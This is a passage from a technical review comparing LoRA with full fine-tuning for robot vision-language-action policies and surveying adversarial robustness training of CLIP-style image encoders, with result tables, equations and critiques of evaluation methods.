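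The 0.02 difference between the two has a margin of error of about 0.11, so the data are also consistent with a true loss of 0.10. Detecting a loss of that size four times out of five would have taken nearly 200 attempts per configuration. The falls to 0.43 and 0.14 are far larger than the margin, so the sample is big enough to show that the treatment of the encoder matters, but it is too small to show that LoRA and full fine-tuning perform equally well.

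Results from small samples also vary a lot in simulation. In *CrossVLA*, Liu (2026) trained a rank-32 LoRA update to OpenVLA on pairs of better and worse actions, and the policy succeeded in 62% of 50 attempts on LIBERO's Object suite. With the same weights, it succeeded in 75% of 100 further attempts that differed only in the simulator's random seeds.

Ferchau and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and testing one trained policy more times would not measure the variation between runs. Lyngset and colleagues trained each variant of their small reinforcement-learning policies 100 times. Rank 1 was reliably enough for four easy simulated tasks, such as opening a window. On a basketball task it failed in many runs but not all, so a single run could have suggested either that rank 1 was enough or that it wasn't. Their policies received 39 numbers describing the scene instead of images,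 so they had no visual encoder to adapt.

### The rank of the change that full fine-tuning makes

Full fine-tuning has no rank limit, and Ferchau and colleagues measured how many directions it changed in π0. For each MLP layer they subtracted the weights before training from the weights after it, and computed the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the difference ΔW. The share of the change in its k strongest directions is

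$$E(k)=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

E(k) is called the cumulative energy. The best rank-k approximation of ΔW has an error of √(1 − E(k)) times the Frobenius norm of ΔW. If the singular values are 3, 2 and 1, the largest accounts for 9/14 of the energy, or 64%, so the best rank-1 approximation has an error of about 60% of that norm.

The 32 strongest directions held about 57% of the energy in the action expert but only about 37% in the language backbone, so even the best rank-32 approximation in the backbone would be off by 79% of the size of the change. Reaching 95% of the energy took an average of 441 directions in the action expert, 597 in the encoder and 1,402 in the backbone. Some matrices in the backbone's last layer needed about 3,500 of a possible 4,096.

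Yet on the robot, rank 32 in the backbone and action expert seemed to work about as well as full fine-tuning. Ferchau and colleagues infer that the task depends on only a small part of the weight change from full fine-tuning, and that the rest may be noise. This is plausible because the optimiser rescales each weight's step separately, which can spread the change across many directions even if the task doesn't need them.

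LoRA learns its own weight change rather than copying the one full fine-tuning makes, so it may do the task equally well even if the fully fine-tuned model depends on the weaker directions of its change. A direct test would keep only the 32 strongest directions of the full fine-tuning change in each layer and run the robot with the resulting weights. The researchers report no such test.

The energy figures also poorly predict where LoRA works. The encoder needed far fewer directions than the language backbone to reach 95% of the energy, but the two needed similar shares of their maximum possible rank, at 52% and 47% respectively. Yet low-rank adapters were enough for the backbone and not for the encoder.

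*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) found a similar spread in language models trained to follow multi-step procedures, but LoRA did worse there. In a model with 3 billion parameters trained on travel tasks, the 128 strongest directions held only 42.5% of the weight change's energy. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA in all three domains and at every rank tested. LoRA's score on the travel tasks fell from 3.69 to 3.10 as the rank rose. A lack of capacity does not explain this fall, because a higher-rank update can express everything that a lower-rank one can. Some of LoRA's disadvantage probably came from the training procedure. Still, when the change is widely spread, LoRA can match full fine-tuning or fall well short of it, and we cannot conclude from the spectrum that the remainder is noise.

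### Adapters in every component

In *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026), Kim, Bae and colleagues tested LoRA on an AgileX PiPER, an arm missing from most pre-training data. They adapted two policies, π0 and SmolVLA (about 450 million parameters), to four tasks: opening a pot, pouring a block into a basket, pressing a button, and moving a toy grape. Each task had 120 demonstrations. They trained some policies on one task and others on all four together. The published success rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 attempts per task. The table shows the average success rate over the four tasks, in per cent.

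| Rank | π0, one task | π0, four tasks | SmolVLA, one task | SmolVLA, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 16 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 63.3 | 25.0 |
| 32 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 81.7 | 31.7 |
| 64 | 78.3 | 48.3 | 85.0 | 55.0 |
| 128 | 93.3 | 60.0 | 91.7 | 60.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.7 | 83.3 | 93.3 | 86.7 |

With rank-32 LoRA, π0 reached about half the success rate it reached with full fine-tuning. The ratio was similar on the assembly bench when the encoder had only adapters (0.43 against 0.76), so the plateau at rank 32 may depend on fully training the encoder. At rank 128, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on single tasks but not when one policy had to learn all four. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to tasks competing for the same few directions. However, they trained all methods under identical conditions, and if those included a shared learning rate, the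 results may understate how well the low ranks can perform.

LoRA-SP starts with 128 directions per layer. A small added network scores them for each input, and the layer uses only the highest-scoring ones. In SmolVLA, the method kept an average of 84 directions in the encoder, 35 in the language model and 34 in the action expert.

Kim and colleagues also examined how full fine-tuning changed π0. Adapting it to the PiPER changed more directions in every component than adapting it to a Franka arm, which was in its pre-training data. Unfamiliar hardware therefore seems to need a higher rank throughout the policy, and the highest in the encoder.

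### The language backbone and the action expert in simulation

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) compare adapting the language backbone with adapting the action expert. Their VLAFlow policies follow the π0 design and use a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. They pre-trained one policy on about 5,000 hours of robot recordings, adapted it to LIBERO, and ran 500 attempts per suite. They placed adapters only on the query and value matrices, two of the four matrices in each attention layer.

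| Components with adapters | Rank | Adapter parameters (millions) | Goal (%) | Long (%) | Average of four suites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action expert | 128 | 25.9 | 64.8 | 49.4 | 71.5 |
| Action expert | 512 | 103.8 | 68.8 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
| Language backbone, with action expert trained in full | 128 | 47.2 | 99.2 | 92.2 | 96.2 |
| Language backbone, with action expert trained in full | 256 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 92.2 | 97.1 |
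| Both | 128 | 73.1 | 97.8 | 89.2 | 95.7 |
| Both | 256 | 146.3 | 98.8 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| None (full fine-tuning) | – | – | 98.0 | 95.2 | 97.5 |

Adding rank-128 adapters to the language backbone raised average success from 71.5% to 95.7%. Giving the action expert four times the rank raised it only to 78.6%. Low-rank adaptation worked well for the action expert, since replacing its full training with rank-128 adapters lowered success by only half a percentage point.

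The gap was largest on Goal and Long. In Goal, only the instruction changes between tasks, so the policy cannot succeed by responding to the scene alone. That may be why changes to the backbone mattered so much there. The runs that adapted only the action expert may also have done worse because they had no adapters on the MLP layers, as attention-only LoRA did worse in language models too.

In the condition that Xia and colleagues call "VLM-side LoRA", the backbone had adapters but the encoder had none, so the result doesn't show whether low-rank updates are enough for an encoder. If the encoder stayed frozen, as components without adapters usually do, LIBERO required little or no change to it.

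### Why the encoder needs more change in some settings

LIBERO was a much easier test for the encoder than the assembly bench. The VLAFlow pre-training data included DROID, which was recorded with the same type of Franka arm that LIBERO simulates. Xia and colleagues also reached 97.0% on LIBERO with a policy that had no robot pre-training, and they treat the benchmark as a check of basic ability. On the assembly bench, π0 scored zero before fine-tuning. The UR5e arm may not have been the problem, because Kim and colleagues list it among the arms in pre-training data. The unusual camera positions and small parts more likely explain why the encoder had to change so much.

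Other experiments show that LoRA can be enough to adapt an encoder. Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, tuned the learning rate separately for full fine-tuning and LoRA. They changed the appearance, layout, objects and instructions of 40 LIBERO tasks at once and trained five policy architectures on 20 new demonstrations per task. Without adaptation, π0 succeeded in 25.2% of attempts. It reached 73.4% with rank-32 LoRA throughout the model, including the encoder, and 76.8% with full fine-tuning. Across the five architectures, LoRA was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points behind full fine-tuning. The experiments used five training seeds and 50 attempts per task.

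The same team tested OpenVLA-OFT on a real xArm-7. After a change in lighting, the policy succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts with rank-32 LoRA on every linear layer and in 25 with full fine-tuning, so low-rank updates to the encoder can work on a physical robot. But the unadapted policy succeeded in 4 to 7 of 30 attempts under five of the six altered conditions, so it had less to learn than π0 did on the assembly bench. The two experiments also differ in learning rates and encoders, and none of these studies varies the factors one at a time.

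The kind of change matters too. Syed and colleagues fine-tuned one component at a time and measured how far its weights moved relative to their original size:

$$\rho=\frac{\lVert\theta^{*}-\theta\rVert_2}{\lVert\theta\rVert_2}$$

Here θ is the component's weights before training and θ* is its weights afterwards. Changes in appearance moved the visual encoder most, changes in wording moved the language backbone most, and new objects mainly moved the encoder and the part that outputs actions. This pattern held in all five architectures. For every combination of architecture and change, the component that moved most on LIBERO also moved most on CALVIN, a second simulated benchmark.

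The measure shows where training moved the weights, but not whether a component had to change. A large component may move a lot to compensate for errors elsewhere. Still, the pattern fits both conflicting results. New cameras and parts would mainly affect the encoder, as on the assembly bench, while different instructions in the same scene would mainly affect the language backbone, as in LIBERO's Goal suite.

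The amount of data may also determine whether training the encoder helps. The official LoRA setup for π0 and π0.5 leaves the whole encoder trainable, according to *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025). *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) froze the encoder when adapting π0.5 with about 150 samples per task on MetaWorld, another simulator, and about 600 on LIBERO. In its preliminary runs, a trainable encoder was the main cause of severe losses after the adapters were merged into the model. The assembly bench had 800 demonstrations, which may have been enough to train an encoder without damaging it.

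### Dividing a small parameter budget

When adapter parameters are limited, a developer has to decide where to put them. On the assembly bench, Ferchau and colleagues tried rank 16 in the language backbone with rank 128 in the action expert, and the reverse. Both splits scored 0.69, no better than rank 32 throughout. Syed and colleagues agree that an even split works at rank 32, but found that it falls behind uneven splits when there are fewer adapter parameters.

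One method uses ten unlabelled observations to estimate which components a new setting will affect, then assigns each component a rank before training. With about half the adapter parameters of rank 32, it raised π0's success on the altered LIBERO tasks to 76.3%, compared with 64.8% when the same number of parameters was split evenly. Putting the whole budget into the component that moved most gave only 58.4%, and a random split gave 44.2%. The random split shows that uneven ranks alone do not help. The low score for a single component is less surprising, because these tasks changed both the images and the instructions.

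*VLA-ZO* (2026) supports adapting the action expert, using a training method that estimates updates without computing gradients. At rank 16, action-expert adapters with 1.25 million parameters performed about as well as encoder adapters with 4.71 million, and adapted much faster. This seems to conflict with VLAFlow, where adapters on the action expert alone did badly. But gradient-free estimates usually become noisier as the number of parameters grows, which favours smaller sets of adapters, so the *VLA-ZO* result may not carry over to gradient-based training.

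The benefit of placing adapters well was clearest when only the instructions changed. Syed and colleagues put rank-3 adapters, with 3.1 million parameters in total, on the later layers of OpenVLA-OFT's language backbone. On the xArm-7, the adapted policy succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts, compared with 22 after full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on every linear layer used slightly more parameters but succeeded in only 7 attempts, two more than the unadapted policy.

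## Adversarial training of vision-language models with few trainable parameters

LoRA can adapt a visual encoder to new cameras and objects in at least some settings. Making an encoder resist adversarial attacks is harder, because the attack changes whenever the weights do. Most experiments on adversarial robustness use image classifiers and vision-language models instead of robots, but they train the same kinds of encoder that robot policies use.

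Much of this work starts from CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder map their inputs into one shared space. To classify a photograph, the model compares the image's vector, or embedding, with the embeddings of sentences such as "This is a photo of a dog" and picks the most similar one. Classification is zero-shot when the model has had no training on the classes. Very small perturbations break this classification. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports that a CLIP model with a small encoder, ViT-B/32, classified 87.4% of pet photographs correctly, but only 1.0% after ten PGD steps with a limit of 1/255.

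### Training the whole image encoder

TeCoA and FARE, the two standard defences for CLIP, update every weight in the image encoder and leave the text encoder frozen. TeCoA trains on labelled photographs, usually from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Its loss is the cross-entropy between the model's prediction for the attacked image and the true class, so training pulls the attacked image's embedding towards the sentence for its true class and away from the sentences for the other classes.

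FARE needs neither labels nor text. The attacker looks for the perturbation that moves the image's embedding furthest from where the original CLIP places the clean image, and training reduces that distance:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\lVert f_{\theta}(x+\delta)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Here f_θ is the encoder in training, f_θ₀ is the original encoder, and ε is the limit on the change to each pixel.

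Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, combine the two in a method called CARE. They train two copies of the encoder at once, one with each loss. Averaging the weights of copies trained separately works badly because the copies drift apart, so CARE adds a term to each loss that keeps the copy's output on clean images close to the other copy's. After every step, CARE moves a third set of weights slightly towards the average of the two copies, and this third network is the final model.

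The table compares the methods on CLIP's larger ViT-L/14 encoder. Nguyen and colleagues trained on ImageNet against ten PGD steps with a limit of 4/255, then tested at the same limit with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that adjust their own step sizes. The figures are accuracy in per cent, except for the caption scores, which use CIDEr, a measure of how closely a caption matches human-written ones (higher is better). The captions come from LLaVA, a vision-language model that uses CLIP's image encoder, with each robust encoder swapped in and everything else unchanged.

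| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | 13 unseen datasets, clean | 13 unseen datasets, attacked | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 115.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 31.9 | 88.3 | 35.3 |
| FARE | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 32.4 | 102.4 | 40.9 |
| CARE | 78.1 | 47.1 | 62.2 | 34.5 | 103.6 | 40.5 |

TeCoA does much better than FARE on the ImageNet classes it was trained on, but on new datasets the two are about equally robust and FARE loses less clean accuracy. LLaVA's language model learned to interpret the original CLIP's features, and TeCoA's loss allows those features to change as long as the correct class sentence stays closest. The captioning results are relevant to robots because a policy's projector and language backbone depend on their encoder in the same way, which makes FARE's loss the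 more natural reference for them. However, FARE is weaker when an attacker exceeds the training limit. After training at 2/255, its accuracy under attack on ImageNet was 46.1% at that limit and 16.6% at 4/255, while TeCoA's fell from 62.3% to 37.3%.

CARE's advantage is less certain. With 1,000 attacked images per dataset, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points, and CARE leads TeCoA on ImageNet by 2.8 points. On the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, TeCoA was ahead on attacked ImageNet images, 28.6% to 25.4%. CARE also has to train two full encoders.

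### The part of a robust encoder that LoRA misses

*FullLoRA* looks for a more efficient method by first examining which parameters adversarial training changes. It compares the average size of each parameter group in two copies of ViT-B, a 12-layer vision transformer, one trained normally on CIFAR-10 and the other adversarially. The scale and bias values in the normalisation layers differ most. These layers come just before each attention and MLP block, and plain LoRA leaves them frozen because it adapts only the matrices inside the blocks.

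A low-rank update cannot easily make up for this. Suppose adversarial training would change a layer's scales from s to s′. To get the same effect with the normalisation layer frozen, the next weight matrix would have to become

$$W_0\,\mathrm{diag}(s'/s)=W_0+W_0\big(\mathrm{diag}(s'/s)-I\big)$$

If many of the scales change, the added term has high rank, and a rank-32 update can only approximate it. The new biases add a constant to the output, which an update to the weights alone cannot do.

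FullLoRA places a new trainable normalisation layer in front of the LoRA matrices:

$$h=W_0x+BA\cdot \mathrm{LN}(x),\qquad \mathrm{LN}(x)=s\odot\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+b$$

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the input vector, and s and b are the trained scale and bias. Dividing by σ(x) makes the correction nonlinear in x, so, like a bottleneck adapter, it cannot be merged into W₀. The researchers call the extra computation negligible. FullLoRA also adds adapters to the layer that turns image tiles into vectors and to the classification head.

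With the new layer, the output of BA still covers at most r directions, so the update still cannot represent the full-rank rescaling above. The scale s adds no capacity because training can fold it into A. The layer does add division by σ(x) and a constant offset, and it probably makes A and B easier to train.

The researchers trained ViT-B on each dataset against ten-step PGD attacks and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255. Full fine-tuning updated 85 million parameters, compared with 4.7 million for plain LoRA at rank 32 and 4.9 million for FullLoRA. Accuracy is given in per cent.

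| Dataset | Full, clean | Full, attacked | LoRA, clean | LoRA, attacked | FullLoRA, clean | FullLoRA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.8 | 48.3 | 84.1 | 45.1 | 87.2 | 47.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.0 | 27.5 | 63.9 | 22.5 | 61.2 | 25.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 44.8 | 22.1 | 45.1 | 18.4 | 45.3 | 20.8 |
| Imagenette | 93.4 | 67.6 | 94.0 | 60.0 | 93.5 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet | 73.8 | 47.4 | 73.8 | 42.3 | 74.0 | 45.2 |

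Plain LoRA is 3 to 8 points less robust than full fine-tuning, and FullLoRA is 1 to 4 points less. On CIFAR-10, FullLoRA loses 1.3 points under attack but gains 4.3 on clean images, which many users would accept. A badly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain LoRA's gap, because the researchers used a rate 50 times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning.

The normalisation layer accounts for less than half of FullLoRA's gain over plain LoRA. On CIFAR-10, extending LoRA to the input layer and classification head raised attacked accuracy from 45.1% to 46.3%, and adding the normalisation layer raised it to 46.9%. Training only the existing normalisation layers gave 21.0% under attack and 35.6% on clean images, so training the parameters that differ most between the two models is far from enough to produce robustness. Unfreezing those layers alongside LoRA would be simpler, add only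 0.04 million trainable parameters and keep the update mergeable, but the main comparisons do not include this option.

Raising FullLoRA's rank from 8 to 32 increased its accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.1% to 46.9%, and rank 64 reached only 47.1%, still about one percentage point below full fine-tuning. The order of the three methods was the same on two other vision transformers, under an attack that uses no gradients, and after training with MART, an improved adversarial objective.

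### AdvCLIP-LoRA: a few images per class

FullLoRA's smallest experiment used thousands of images. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie et al., 2025) used 1, 4 or 16 per class, which is closer to the situation of a robot with few demonstrations. Its method, AdvCLIP-LoRA, adds rank-2 updates to the matrices in both CLIP encoders.

Training starts with a random A and a B of zeros, as in ordinary LoRA. Each iteration draws a new batch of images. Let ℓ(W, δ) be the average loss on this batch when the same perturbation δ is added to every image. The trainer first moves δ in the direction that raises ℓ and projects it back into the allowed set Δ:

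$$\delta'=\Pi_{\Delta}\big(\delta+\eta_\delta\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(W,\delta)\big)$$

It then adds the new perturbation δ′ to the images and moves both LoRA matrices in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$A'=A-\eta_w\,\nabla_A\,\ell(W,\delta'),\qquad B'=B-\eta_w\,\nabla_B\,\ell(W,\delta')$$

Here W is W₀ + BA, and η_δ and η_w are the two learning rates. This algorithm carries the perturbation over from one iteration to the next and takes one step using the gradient's size as well as its sign, whereas PGD would restart the perturbation for each batch and take several steps using only the sign. In the experiments, Ghiasvand and colleagues also tried up to ten perturbation steps per weight update.

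They prove that the one-step version converges. Let f(W, δ) be the average loss for weights W and perturbation δ, and let Φ(W) be the worst-case loss, the maximum of f over the allowed δ. Under their assumptions, the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient of Φ is no larger than a chosen tolerance. Halving the tolerance takes about four times as many iterations and sixteen times as many gradient evaluations. The worst-case loss may still be high at such a point, so the theorem does not guarantee a robust model.

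The theorem also assumes that f is strongly concave in δ. For fixed weights, the loss must be shaped like an upside-down bowl, with a single worst perturbation that gradient ascent can find. This assumption fails even for a linear classifier, whose cross-entropy loss is convex in the input. A network of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, is linear within each of many small regions of its input space, so the loss is convex within each region too. Transformers use smoother functions, but nothing in their design makes the loss concave. PGD seems to work on real networks because different starting points lead to similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues observed, not because the loss has only one maximum.

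Another gap is that the proof uses a single perturbation δ for all images, while standard adversarial training lets the attacker choose a new one for each image. A shared perturbation can't raise the average loss more than perturbations chosen separately for each image, so the theorem covers a weaker attacker even when its assumptions hold.

The next table shows accuracy in per cent for CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder with 4 images per class, averaged over three random seeds. The attack is PGD with 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 2, presumably in units of 1/255. "Robust LoRA" means AdvCLIP-LoRA with ten perturbation steps.

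| Dataset | Ordinary LoRA, clean | Ordinary LoRA, attacked | Robust LoRA, clean | Robust LoRA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 71.5 | 5.1 | 65.9 | 45.1 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 95.2 | 29.2 | 95.0 | 89.4 |
| DTD (textures) | 63.7 | 6.7 | 59.6 | 44.5 |
| Food101 | 83.1 | 2.2 | 82.6 | 65.4 |
| Oxford Pets | 90.0 | 10.1 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Flowers102 | 93.5 | 7.6 | 89.4 | 77.8 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 80.4 | 4.0 | 76.6 | 58.5 |
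| SUN397 (scenes) | 72.2 | 6.2 | 71.0 | 59.9 |

Averaged over the eight datasets, accuracy under attack rises from about 9% to 65%, while clean accuracy falls from about 81% to 79%. The results depend heavily on the number of images per class. On ImageNet, the same training with one image per class lowers clean accuracy from 70.2% to 42.9% and reaches only 22.4% under attack. With 16 images per class, clean accuracy is 67.0% and accuracy under attack is 57.6%.

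These results look surprisingly good, since the rank-2 update reached 57.6% at 2/255 with only sixteen images per class, a little over 1% of ImageNet's training set. Nguyen and colleagues tested FARE and TeCoA with a larger encoder and the whole training set, and the two reached 46.1% and 62.3% at the same limit. But Nguyen and colleagues used AutoAttack, while the main results for AdvCLIP-LoRA rely on PGD and the single-step FGSM attack. AdvCLIP-LoRA's training perturbations may also have been weaker than their limit of 10/255 suggests, since the researchers found the gradients too small to move δ effectively at the start and had to raise δ's learning rate.

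Low-rank adversarial training can also fail outright. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) reports that training CLIP's LoRA matrices on ordinary PGD images made performance collapse on some datasets, even on clean images. Training on a changing curriculum of attacks avoided these collapses and raised Caltech101 accuracy under attack to 72.9%, compared with 61.0% for ordinary PGD training and 29.2% for LoRA trained on clean data. The 29.2% figure matches the four-image result of Ghiasvand and colleagues to two decimals, so it may come from their experiment, in which case the three models may not have faced the same attacks.

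### AdvLoRA: starting from the pretrained weights

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvLoRA, which changes how the two LoRA matrices are initialised. AdvLoRA divides the columns of each pretrained matrix W₀ into as many clusters as the rank, then uses the cluster centres and each column's distances to them as the initial values of the two matrices. A short optimisation brings the product of the matrices as close to W₀ as the rank allows. In the layer, this product is multiplied by a trainable factor that starts at 0.001, so the model's behaviour hardly changes at first.

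The closest rank-10 approximation of a matrix consists of its ten strongest axes. AdvLoRA's update therefore starts roughly along the directions that the layer already amplifies most, whereas ordinary LoRA starts from random ones. A low-rank update has to weaken the most amplified directions to lower the layer's worst-case gain, so this starting point might help robustness. Ji and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they show that training loss falls faster early on.

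They adapted BLIP, another vision-language model, to find the right caption for an image or video and the right image or video for a caption. The score is recall, the share of queries whose correct match is among the first 1, 5 or 10 results, averaged over the three cut-offs and both directions. Training and testing used the same attack, PGD with three steps at 1/255, applied to a fifth of the frames in each video. All figures in the table are recall under attack, in per cent.

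| Method | Trained values (millions) | Flickr30K (images) | MSCOCO (images) | DiDeMo (video) | MSR-VTT (video) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, clean data | 223 | 36.9 | 66.2 | 26.9 | 6.2 |
| Full fine-tuning, adversarial | 223 | 76.0 | 73.7 | 50.3 | 39.9 |
| LoRA, clean data | 2.8 | 75.3 | 58.4 | 52.5 | 25.3 |
| LoRA, adversarial | 2.8 | 76.8 | 57.7 | 54.2 | 38.8 |
| UniAdapter (bottleneck adapters), adversarial | 19.5 | 78.4 | 66.4 | 57.9 | 59.5 |
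| AdvLoRA, adversarial | 2.8 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 58.1 | 62.3 |

AdvLoRA has the highest recall on all four datasets, beating full adversarial fine-tuning, which is the opposite of the FullLoRA result. The learning rate may explain part of this. Ji and colleagues list one rate per dataset, 10⁻⁵ for the image tasks, and if every method used it, plain LoRA probably learned too slowly. On MSCOCO, plain LoRA's recall was slightly lower after adversarial training than after clean training, which may mean the update barely changed the model. Tuning the learning rate for each method could narrow AdvLoRA's lead.

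The attack is also mild. On Flickr30K, LoRA trained on clean data kept 75.3% recall and no defence exceeded 78.8%, so the test barely distinguishes the methods. On MSCOCO, twenty PGD steps lowered AdvLoRA's recall only from 76.1% to 75.4%, and an attack using only the model's outputs and at most 500 queries left it at 81.6%. Ji and colleagues give no matching figures for full fine-tuning under these attacks, so the results from the longer attack support AdvLoRA's robustness but don't show that it is more robust than full fine-tuning.

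FullLoRA saved more training time than AdvLoRA. It took 8.4 hours on CIFAR-10, 25% less than the 11.2 hours for full fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues measured savings of 6% in time and 15% in memory for AdvLoRA. By the earlier count of multiplications, LoRA should save almost nothing with the ten attack steps that FullLoRA uses, so the 25% saving probably depends on the software and hardware.

### Training only the prompts

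Adversarial prompt tuning trains even fewer parameters. CLIP receives a sequence of trained vectors followed by the class name, instead of a fixed sentence such as "This is a photo of a dog". According to Fu and Zhang, APT and AdvPT train only this text prompt. APT builds on the observation that a defence's success depends heavily on the wording of the prompt, and AdvPT aligns the trained prompts with the embeddings of attacked images. FAP trains prompts for both images and text, with a loss that balances the features of clean and attacked images.

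*Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2023) tests AdvPT on ViT-B/16 with 40 PGD steps. Accuracy under attack rose from 6.6% to 19.9% on ImageNet, from 6.4% to 37.4% on Flowers102, and from 24.4% to 41.9% on Oxford Pets. Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 66.1% to 69.1%. AdvCLIP-LoRA with four images per class reached 45.1%, 77.8% and 82.0% on the same three datasets. The attacks and training data differ, so the size of the gap means little, but AdvCLIP-LoRA should have an advantage because its weight updates can change the image features.

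Ghiasvand and colleagues also plot their method above APT and FAP on ViT-B/32 with 16 images per class, and report that some prompt methods had lower clean accuracy than CLIP without further training. They took the results for the prompt methods from another paper instead of rerunning those methods.

When the image encoder is frozen, a trained text prompt cannot change the displaced embedding of an attacked image. It can only move the class text embeddings so that fewer attacked images are misclassified. This helps a classifier, but it does not help components that use the image features directly, such as the language model in LLaVA or the projector and everything after it in a robot policy. An attacker who knows the trained prompt can also optimise directly against the new class boundaries.

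Prompts inside the image encoder can change its features, but they also make it easier to design an attack incorrectly. *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (2024) points out that a network's gradient usually changes when the prompt is removed. An attack that uses the gradient without the prompt therefore follows the wrong direction and makes the defence look stronger than it is. When the attack included the prompt in every gradient step, the robust accuracy of earlier adversarially trained prompt methods fell almost to zero.

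### Attack strength and unfamiliar images

The main methods differ so much in their tests that their accuracy figures cannot be ranked against each other.

| Method | What it trains | Limit in testing | Strongest gradient attack in the main results | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, FARE, CARE | Whole image encoder | 2/255 and 4/255 | AutoAttack | ImageNet and 13 unseen datasets |
| FullLoRA | Rank-32 LoRA with normalisation | 8/255 | AutoAttack | Same dataset as training |
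| AdvCLIP-LoRA | Rank-2 LoRA in both encoders | 2/255 | PGD, 20 steps | Same classes as training |
| AdvLoRA | Rank-10 LoRA in attention and MLP layers | 1/255 | PGD, 3 steps | Same dataset as training |

The reported robustness of one method on one dataset can vary widely. Fu and Zhang list TeCoA at 38.4% on Oxford Pets under PGD at 1/255. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained it on ImageNet with an encoder of the same size, it reached nearly the same accuracy, 37.8%, under a stronger attack with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

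PGD usually overstates robustness somewhat, even for adversarially trained models. On CIFAR-10, all the main FullLoRA results were 4 to 5 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD. Raising PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered them by less than half a point, so more steps cannot replace a different kind of attack. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) finds a smaller gap at 1/255, where a fully fine-tuned CLIP encoder scored 35.1% under PGD and 33.6% under AutoAttack, averaged over 14 datasets. The gap can be much larger if a defence makes gradients uninformative without removing the model's weak points. AutoAttack helps detect this because some of its attacks use a different loss and one uses no gradients.

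Prompt methods that report results under stronger attacks still need this kind of scrutiny. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) trains prompts on 16 images per class with two PGD steps at 1/255. It reports 68.9% robust accuracy on Oxford Pets at 4/255 under the two gradient attacks in AutoAttack. TeCoA with ViT-L/14 reached 55.2% on Oxford Pets at 4/255 after training on ImageNet at the full 4/255, without any images from Oxford Pets. Robustness to an attack four times larger than the one used in training would be remarkable, so it would be useful to test the method with an attack designed around its prompting loop.

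The same caution applies to defences that correct the image or its features at test time without any training. In Fu and Zhang's survey, one such defence, COLA, scored 77.2% on Oxford Pets, twice TeCoA's score. Fu and Zhang describe the attack only as ten-step PGD at 1/255 and do not state whether the gradients passed through COLA's correction step. If they did not, the attack was optimised against a different model from the one tested.

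Training and testing on the same classes also does not show how well robustness carries over to new images. In the ViT-L/14 test, TeCoA's accuracy under attack fell from 44.3% on ImageNet to 31.9% on the unseen datasets, though some of these datasets are harder. The results above for FullLoRA, AdvCLIP-LoRA and AdvLoRA include no comparable test. A low-rank update trained on a few images might protect only the features that separate the training classes, leaving a robot unprotected when it encounters an unfamiliar object.

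The choice of training images may help with this. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* trained CLIP on attacked web images and their captions, using a loss that pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. The resulting model was more robust across the 14 datasets than models from earlier full fine-tuning methods. Using the same kind of loss on ImageNet labels did not help, so the varied images and captions seem to matter more than the loss.

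Which layers are updated may also matter. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) finds that robustness and clean accuracy in adversarially fine-tuned models depend partly on different depths of the network. Its method, R-Adapt, uses this to raise robustness on 18 benchmarks with little loss of accuracy on clean images, and it also works on LLaVA. If only a few layers matter for robustness, a developer could put small adapters on them and leave the rest of the encoder unchanged.

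## Keeping robustness when a hardened model learns a new task

All the methods so far start from an ordinary model and make it robust. A developer may instead download a hardened model, which resists attacks but cannot yet do the task. Fine-tuning it on ordinary demonstrations can remove most of that resistance while its success rate goes up, so the developer cannot detect the loss by testing without attacks.

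### Why clean training erodes robustness

If an attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε, and ε is small, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\approx\;L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\rVert_1$$

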